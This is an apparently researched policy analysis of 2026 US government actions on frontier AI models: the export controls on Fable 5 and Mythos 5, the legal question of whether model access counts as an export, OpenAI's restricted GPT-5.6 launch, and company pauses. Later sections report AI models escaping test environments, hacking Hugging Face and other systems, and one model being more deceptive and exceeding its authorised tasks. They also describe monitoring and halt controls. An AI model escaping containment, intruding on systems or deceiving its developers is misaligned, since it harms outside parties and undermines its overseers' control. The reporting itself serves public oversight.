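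On the public evidence, the finding was too weak to justify removing a product used around the world. The government's case would look much stronger if the NSA's check or the later tests had found that the bypass worked on harder targets. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for this kind of information in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). Their twelve questions covered the technical evaluations behind the order, whether the department had held every model to the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. They also offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, a sensible way to check the evidence without publishing a method of attack.

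### Was it retaliation?

Some people suspected from the first day that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had repeatedly been willing to weaken export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", as CyberScoop reported. The digital rights group EFF argued that the government had singled out one company for harsh treatment while asking others only to take part in a voluntary review.

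Judge Lin's rulings on the administration's earlier measures make this suspicion reasonable. Fortune reported that on the Sunday after the shutdown, Hegseth wrote that his department had kicked the company out "forever" and that "every passing day" proved it right. In another sign of politics, a source told Axios that the administration viewed Moussouris, whom Anthropic had consulted, as a "radical Democrat". By Axios' account, though, that complaint concerned events after the models had gone offline, so it cannot explain the order.

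There is also good evidence against the theory. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had no obvious reason to help punish it. Bessent and Wiles had led the effort to repair relations with the company in April, and both were at the Friday meeting. Cai and Haslett name eight officials who took part in the meeting or the calls, and Hegseth and Emil Michael are not among them. Sacks, who has accused Anthropic of being "woke", denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said the jailbreak should be easy to resolve. The government dropped the controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon kept its ban.

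Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI who has criticised the administration's treatment of Anthropic, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, wrote that a company which describes its product "as a munition in every press release" will eventually find a government that believes it. Kahn (2026) quotes both men in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

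Distrust is probably the most likely explanation. "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance," one official told Axios, adding that those people now had doubts. "They screwed us," the official said. Officials who felt this way, and had just argued with Anthropic about a suspicious customer, would have been quick to take a technical objection as a sign that the company wasn't serious. Another source said that if perfect safeguards were impossible, an "attitude fix" might be enough to end the dispute. A US official later said Anthropic now understood that it needed to be on the same side as the government.

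These remarks suggest that officials wanted deference as well as a patch. This differs from punishing a company for its opinions, but it means officials might have called another developer with the same flaw and a better relationship with the White House, and given it a week to fix the problem.

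## Whether export law covers the use of an AI model

Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5. But the models stayed on servers in a data centre, and customers sent prompts and received answers. The letter restricted this service only if answering someone's prompt counts as exporting the model to them. Lutnick withdrew the controls before any court decided whether it does.

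### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology". The act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a good, a program or another technology, as quoted in the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For example, a jet engine is a good, and the drawings a factory needs to build one are technology.

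A company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export, and it counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a German engineer with a green card is not one.

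Exporters normally look up their products on a published control list, but BIS can bypass the list by sending an "is informed" letter like the one to Anthropic. BIS sent Nvidia such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Shipping a chip to China is clearly the export of a good, but people dispute whether a prompt to Fable 5 involves an item at all and whether it counts as an export.

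### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, and a section of the act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1).

The regulation lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users, or be put to military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Lutnick required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times. That covered Canadian programmers as well as Chinese intelligence officers, and it covered Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time.

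Mayer Brown thinks the finding of risk had some factual basis, given what was publicly known about the models' hacking abilities. But it found no precedent for using that risk to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

The government could answer that goods are often diverted through friendly countries. A front company in Berlin can buy something and pass it on to Moscow, and a worldwide requirement lets officials check each buyer. Checking each buyer works reasonably well for chips, which companies buy in large orders, but not for a chatbot with a huge number of individual users. The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* that Anthropic would have needed licences covering every affected foreign national.

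Section 4817(b)(1) lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a worldwide control better because it does not depend on a military-intelligence user. But the act requires an interagency and public notice process before the department identifies an emerging technology. In their June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members asked whether he had followed that process and on what basis he could bypass it. Lutnick acted three days after Anthropic released the models, which left hardly any time for public notice.

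The regulation allows a quick, private letter, but only for a narrow purpose. Lutnick in effect used such a letter for the broad purpose in the section of the act, which has a slower process. Even if that is legal, he still needed an item that the regulations cover and a transaction that counts as exporting it.

### Weights, answers and access

Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that government lawyers could have meant to control the model's weights, certain dangerous answers, or any use of the running model.

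| Object of the control | Is it "technology"? | Does an ordinary user receive it? | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Probably | No | Foreign staff at the developer who work with the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if someone needs the information to make or use a controlled item | Yes | Foreign users who get that kind of help |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful | The user receives answers, but not the model | All foreign persons, and customers abroad |

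Export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, since giving them to a foreign engineer looks much like giving them the drawings for an engine. A control on the weights would have affected Anthropic's own foreign researchers, including some of the people needed to fix the flaw that worried the government, but not Fable 5's customers, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein adds that a lasting control would make it very hard for American developers to hire foreign talent.

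Controlling a model's answers would come closest to addressing what officials said they feared. If Fable 5 wrote a working exploit for a foreign user, the answer might count as information necessary for using cyberattack software, and the user would clearly have received it. Most answers would be unaffected, because sharing ordinary information such as a recipe with a foreigner doesn't require a licence. A developer could also comply by blocking the dangerous answers, which Anthropic was already trying to do with its classifiers.

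But Lutnick does not seem to have written that kind of order. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, he required a licence for the models by name and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make or use.

The sentence Bloomberg quoted from the letter covers the "export, re-export, or transfer" of the models and does not mention access. Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving customers and argued that it was not exporting anything, but it would have risked criminal penalties on a disputed reading of the law. Lutnick had also told Amodei that the goal was to take the models offline.

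His letter of 26 June is further evidence that he regarded use as export. As quoted by Axios, it also exempted the listed organisations' "foreign national employees". These organisations were presumably using the model remotely and did not have its weights, so their employees would have needed an exemption only if using the model counted as receiving it.

### Two prompts

Suppose an Indian engineer on a work visa in California asks Fable 5 to find the bug in a payroll program. The engineer is a foreign person, so releasing technology to them would be a deemed export to India. They receive a few lines of corrected code, while the weights stay on the server. A payroll fix is not information that anyone needs for a controlled item, so Anthropic has exported nothing on the traditional reading of the rules, but on the reading Lutnick apparently used, it has exported Fable 5 to India.

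A customer in Berlin then sends the same prompt. The deemed export rule does not matter here, because the answer leaves the country. The model stays in the country, so Anthropic has sent only text to Germany. Unless that text is itself a controlled item, under the traditional reading there is again no controlled export.

Read literally, the letter covered any destination worldwide, so any customer in Berlin would have lost access, even an American citizen working there. A German engineer with a green card who worked in California would have kept it.

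If both users instead get past the safeguards and receive a working exploit, the government has a much stronger case, because the exploit may count as technology and both users have it. Anthropic might then have needed a licence for those two answers, but that would not mean it needed one for the payroll fix.

Export law could affect their employers too. Many companies build Claude into internal tools, which send code or documents to the model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned clients that letting foreign staff use such a tool could also be a deemed export, even if they never log in to Claude. An American company with even one foreign contractor might have to find out which model each of its programs uses.

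### The case for the government

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning it holds up at first reading, whereas he considered the supply chain designation legally dubious. He was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg reported the letter's contents, so he had to infer the likely legal basis. He also thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export.

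Export law has long covered information as well as machines, and the argument is that some of what Fable 5 can write may be the kind of information it covers. If the safeguards do not work, Anthropic cannot tell in advance which foreign user will get that information, and by the time anyone notices, the user already has it. Blocking all foreign use would then be a precaution, which BIS can impose immediately with an "is informed" letter.

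The strength of this argument depends on how badly the safeguards had failed, and the government has not published the technical evidence on that. If the bypass let people use Fable 5's full hacking ability, the government could reasonably say that only a general block would keep controlled information from foreign users. If it only produced results that much weaker models can match, as Anthropic found, a ban on every answer to every foreigner is very hard to justify as a precaution.

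The government could also cite distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model, which picks up some of the original's abilities. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. Officials might argue that if access lets a rival copy much of what makes a model valuable, giving access is not so different from giving away the technology.

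This is a good argument for controlling heavy users but a weak one for controlling everyone, because neither the engineer nor the Berlin customer can copy Fable 5 by asking one question about payroll software. Limiting how many questions a customer may ask, or requiring a licence for the laboratories suspected of distillation, would address the problem more directly.

### The case against

BIS considered a similar question in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It took the view that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they do not receive the technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown noted that they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The cloud industry learned of the apparent change in position from press reports about that private letter.

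Harvard Law Review makes the fullest case that access is not a "release". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees neither the model's weights nor its design. This reasoning also weakens the argument about dangerous answers, because most of those answers did not yet exist on 12 June.

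The essay compares access to a model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read, and then convert it into object code, which is nearly unreadable. A skilled person can slowly and with difficulty reconstruct something like the source from object code, but the regulations still leave object code out of the deemed export rule. The essay argues that if the chance of reverse engineering does not turn object code into a release, the chance of distillation should not turn a chatbot's answers into one.

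The comparison between distillation and reverse engineering is good but not perfect. Distillation may be much easier to do on a large scale, and the person doing it wants the model's abilities more than its exact design. The comparison could also make it harder to control weights. Because people can't read weights, a lawyer might argue that they resemble object code and that a developer can therefore show them to its foreign staff without a licence. But according to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls weights the technology itself.

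The regulations define technology as information that helps people develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick's letter also did not identify what that would be for Fable 5. The definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, so it could not have been written with Fable 5 in mind.

The case against treating all access to a model as an export seems clearly stronger. It follows BIS's own published reasoning, while under the government's reading, the need for a licence would depend on who the user is, even when the answer is harmless. A narrower control on answers that give real help with cyberattacks would be easier to defend in court, but the government would have to specify which answers it covers.

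### Published software and free speech

Under section 734.7, the export regulations do not apply to published software. Harvard Law Review calls this exception a "plausible out" for Anthropic because so many people were using Fable 5.

The publication exception is awkward for Anthropic to invoke, because the company's best defence is that customers receive only the model's answers, never the model itself. If that is right, Anthropic has sold a service that runs on the model but has not published it. The government has the opposite problem. If every user who gets an answer has received Fable 5, then Anthropic had already given it to the general public by the time Lutnick's letter arrived, which sounds a lot like publication. The exception would not help with Mythos 5 in any case, since only a small group of organisations had that model. The exception fits open models much better.

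The exception reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. Fable 5 usually answers in text, and the order required government approval before a foreign person could read an answer. A judge would probably have more sympathy for someone asking about a contract than for someone asking for an exploit, but the order covered both, which would have made it harder to defend as a narrow security measure.

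The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, bars the president from using emergency powers to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Lutnick relied on a different law that has no such limit, so the bar does not directly affect his order, but it would matter if the government tried to reach the same result through sanctions.

Unlike export controls, sanctions can cover a service without treating it as an item crossing a border, and the Treasury already uses them to restrict certain cloud-based services to Russia. But sanctions are subject to the limit on informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. A 2019 order on foreign threats to American communications technology is also a poor fit, according to the Harvard Law Review, because Trump designed it to deal with imports.

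### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the controls in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to throw out the order, and planned to ask for a temporary block in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

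Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion argued the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law. Legion also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind while AI is moving this fast cannot catch up.

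That may be an exaggeration, since Anthropic's older models were still available and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown. But Legion was a useful plaintiff because it was very different from the military-intelligence users that the regulation describes. It was an American company with colleagues in a friendly country, and it needed the model for office software.

The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, ended without a ruling when Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

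The government therefore never had to defend its reading of the law, and no court has rejected it. If BIS sent another letter, a developer would face the same choice as Anthropic between complying and risking prosecution. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperating may get faster results than suing. That is sensible advice for one company, but if every developer follows it, the legal question may stay open for a long time. Anthropic, meanwhile, changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality.

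### What Congress and BIS have done since

On 12 January 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS could do so if it determined that use of an item might pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

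The bill's supporters were mainly thinking of chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in another country's data centre, and the bill would close this gap. Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. In an announcement published by McCormick's office, they said existing export law "does not explicitly address remote access".

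Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is fairly weak evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency might already have, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 does not settle what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's own opinions on cloud services are better evidence.

The bill might not settle the question for AI models either. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank policy brief that focuses on rented chips, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A definition written for renting bare servers may not cover asking a finished model a question. At the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January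 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The US briefly had a rule on model weights. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes. The requirement was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited chip exports. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it "stifled American innovation". BIS said it would replace the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

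The administration had given up a published control on weights, the part of a model that export law covers most clearly. Thirteen months later, it used a private letter to control much more than weights. The old rule covered only weights, so it would not have helped the administration stop ordinary people from using Fable 5. But the rule gave developers a number they could check before releasing a model.

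Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something similar again by putting models with certain dangerous abilities in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. All developers would then know which abilities worried the government, and Anthropic's rivals would face the same threshold.

BIS has since issued a rule on remote access to chips rather than models. From 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence for advanced chips used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This avoids much of the difficulty in the Fable 5 case. BIS controls the physical chips and sets conditions on how their owner may use them, so it does not have to treat the rental as an export. A developer that runs its model on its own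 servers in the United States ships nothing to which BIS could attach such a condition. BIS (2026) did not mention any control on models when it announced the rule.

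## GPT-5.6 and later releases: informal approval and company restraint

The controls on Fable 5 were still in force when OpenAI was ready to launch its next model, GPT-5.6. This time, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to give the model only to partners that officials had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

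OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because it had "Mythos-like" capability.

### The limited release

On 26 June OpenAI opened the three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described these companies as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman told his staff more bluntly in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. His version seems closer to what happened. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according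 to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The government published no evidence for its request, but OpenAI's test results give the request some support. Sol, the most powerful version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a benchmark for writing exploits while producing about a third as much output. When OpenAI tested Sol on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety policy.

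It is harder to see why Terra needed the same limits. OpenAI described its performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, an earlier model. All three versions got better at hacking when they had longer to reason, so officials may have had a reason for limiting Terra, but they did not give one publicly.

OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and network defenders. It had agreed to the process because it thought this was the "strongest path to broader availability" within weeks.

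OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, had examined it. OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington during the testing to answer questions. CAISI's involvement suited OpenAI, whose executive Chris Lehane had said in June that the company would press Trump to put CAISI in charge of evaluations (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). He named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials involved (Quartz, 2026), but did not list the changes. Anthropic had published a list of commitments when Fable 5 came back, but any terms OpenAI accepted are unknown.

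The two sides disagreed about whether the government had approved the release. A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official was right as a matter of law, since nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, but this does not explain why officials had been approving OpenAI's customers one at a time.

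### Why OpenAI agreed

OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's best models off the market with a letter that arrived late on a Friday afternoon, and Lutnick could have sent OpenAI a similar letter. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed that, with Fable so recent, AI companies needed to keep the government happy.

Agreeing also required little of OpenAI. The limited release lasted 13 days, which OpenAI could use for further safety tests. Refusing might have led to a longer shutdown, a lawsuit, and trouble with a government that buys its products. In July, Altman confirmed that he was still talking to the administration about the government possibly taking a stake in OpenAI. There's no evidence that these talks affected the release, but a company in such talks has another reason to avoid a dispute.

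OpenAI may also have thought the request was reasonable. Altman told CNBC that companies need to be confident in their safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

An informal arrangement is hard to challenge. Legion LegalTech could sue over the Fable controls because they were set out in a letter. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court, and a customer left off the list may never learn that officials turned it down.

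In a letter dated 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain this practice (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a developer, "formally or informally", to change a model or face a possible export control. They also asked how officials recorded such requests, and how a company could respond to the evidence or appeal.

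### Comparing OpenAI's treatment with Anthropic's

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| What it used | An export control letter that threatened penalties | A request |
| Main stated concern | A way round Fable 5's safeguards | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Who had access under the limits | No customers for two weeks, then more than 100 organisations, for Mythos 5 only | About 20 companies |
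| Time until general access | 19 days, for Fable 5 | 13 days |

Axios concluded on 26 June that OpenAI's situation showed Anthropic was no longer being singled out. That seems right about the policy's aim. Officials were worried about models with roughly the hacking ability of Mythos and restricted such models from both companies, one of which had a chief executive on good terms with the White House. By the end of June, each company was supplying a new model to customers the government had cleared.

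If officials' account of 12 June is accurate, the methods differed less than they appear to. Officials say they asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and sent the letter only when Amodei refused, which would mean that both companies received a request and only OpenAI accepted it.

But Anthropic had only an afternoon, compared with OpenAI's month of meetings. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a reported flaw in a product already on sale is more urgent than a possible flaw in an unreleased one. However, Anthropic says it had also briefed the government before its launch, and officials could have raised their concerns then.

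It is also unclear whether officials held the two companies to the same technical standard. In the first talks about Fable 5, they reportedly demanded that Anthropic provide safeguards nobody could bypass. OpenAI said publicly that no single safeguard would stop a determined attacker, and described how it would fix new jailbreaks as people found them. Officials had dropped their demand on Anthropic by the time GPT-5.6 went on general sale, so they may simply have learned from the first case. One source told Axios that the export controls might have been avoidable if government and industry had already agreed on how to grade the severity of a jailbreak.

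The evidence fits a single policy that officials were improvising. OpenAI benefited from going second and from a better relationship with those officials, but outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

### Google, Meta and xAI

In May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta had not signed one by late June, though a spokesperson said the company expected to sign soon.

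Meta and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, both released models in the same week as GPT-5.6. The government does not appear to have restricted either company's choice of customers. Axios reported that Elon Musk described SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 as "Opus-class", comparing it to a line of Anthropic models that the government had left alone. If he was right, the lighter treatment is consistent with a policy based on how capable a model is.

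Grok 4.6, released in August, is a better test. It scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely used index of general ability, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), and again there was no sign of a restricted launch. This is weak evidence of favouritism towards Musk, because GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for a month by then and holding back another model of the same standard would have protected very little. A general index is also a poor measure of hacking ability, which was what worried officials.

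Google's main model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was late for a different reason. Google had planned to release it in June, but by mid-July it was months behind schedule because the company was trying to improve it, particularly at coding, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* quoted Google as saying it was "productively engaged" with the government on testing, but nothing in these reports suggests that officials caused the delay.

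### Open-weight models

A staged release does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the first customers can pass it on. The August framework excluded such models. The government can still test them after release. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found it significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

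Some officials wanted to go further. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively barred Americans from using their models without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Kimi's success revived the idea. American companies were using Chinese open models because they were cheap and nearly as good, so a ban would also have hurt American businesses.

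The five senators argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models were driving customers towards Chinese ones. Their best example was a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because American models refused to help. This is a real drawback of strict safeguards, but it is weaker evidence that government restrictions were driving customers away, because the refusals came from the developers' own safeguards and the senators did not show that fear of officials had made those safeguards stricter.

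### Who chose the early users

The White House continued to approve customers after GPT-5.6. On 17 July CNBC reported that it was now deciding which organisations got access to new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this covered the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. The White House again called participation voluntary.

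CNBC's sources connected this power with Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws. The 28 messages about cleared partners, which the government later withheld, support the main claim. But the first message predates Gold Eagle, so the programme may have taken over an existing practice, or the sources may have confused the two.

### Pauses that the companies chose

On 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 went on general sale, two of OpenAI's most advanced models began attacking computers outside the company without being told to. After escaping from a closed test environment, they broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. The Daily Signal reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days.

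OpenAI stopped some of its research while it tightened security. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, decide which safeguards are enough.

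On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores on its results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. The company also introduced stricter monitoring, under which staff are expected to stop an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

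OpenAI gave the break-in and the evidence about Astra as its reasons and did not mention a government request. This appears to have been an expensive decision that the company made on its own.

Other developers had similar incidents and responded differently. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, in one case because an external evaluator had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic paused some of its work and then resumed most of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). One of Meta's models broke into another company's systems after a contractor gave it internet access. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said "We have not yet had to pause" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). The companies may have had good reasons for responding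 differently, but there was no public rule on when a developer should pause.

After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. In November it described the new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

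During the second pause, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

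There is no public sign that officials asked for the September pause or the shelving. Trump's order would have given them little reason to, because it is about hacking ability, not models that deceive their users.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was already available. The government's role in these two releases is unknown. The cyber director's office listed messages about cleared partners, the last of which is from 17 September, before either model came out.

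### Models used only inside a company

On 24 November Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

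OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and the break-in at Hugging Face supports that view. The models did the damage during a test, so even a thorough government review before release would have come too late to prevent it.

Trump's order ties the government's 30 days of access to a developer's plans to share a model with outside partners. If the developer has no such plans, the order sets no point at which officials should see the model. The August framework reportedly limits employees' access during a review, but this has no effect if no review takes place.

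Biden's reporting requirement, which Trump ended in 2025, had partly covered this because it applied to large models whether or not the developer meant to release them. Had it remained in force, the Commerce Department could not have stopped a dangerous test, but it would have known more about what the companies were building.

There are practical reasons for leaving oversight of internal models to the companies. A developer may have many versions in training and change them every day. A government review takes weeks, while OpenAI's monitors can react within minutes. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year for the work in Trump's AI Action Plan.

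Tests before wider use also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a long-running model that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared only when staff began to use it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and restored limited use. Government testers working from a fixed set of tests could easily have missed the same failures.

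So the developer has to be the first line of defence. But its leaders also decide when that defence is good enough, while they compete with rivals who may not have paused. Outsiders such as Hugging Face carry part of the risk without having agreed to it. A slow or unpredictable review of releases could make these problems worse, because a developer that expects a long wait has a reason to keep its best model in-house and use it for its own research, where the government is least likely to see it.

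## How Britain, the European Union and China deal with frontier developers

American and Chinese companies make most of the world's most capable models, so other governments have to deal with developers based outside their jurisdiction. Britain asks those companies to let it test their models. The European Union has a law that applies to any company offering a model in its market. China has its own frontier developers and controls them through published rules and, according to press reports, unpublished ones.

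### Britain's testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of an international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It has a budget of £66 million a year and pays better salaries than the rest of the civil service, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). Its budget is several times that of CAISI, its American counterpart.

In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had been getting the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI gets more access than a customer would. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave it "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse requests, and let it read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations for misuse. The law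 firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI found over a dozen weaknesses and that OpenAI made fixes in response. AISI says that Anthropic also gave it non-public tools and details of its safeguards.

AISI publishes many of its results. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

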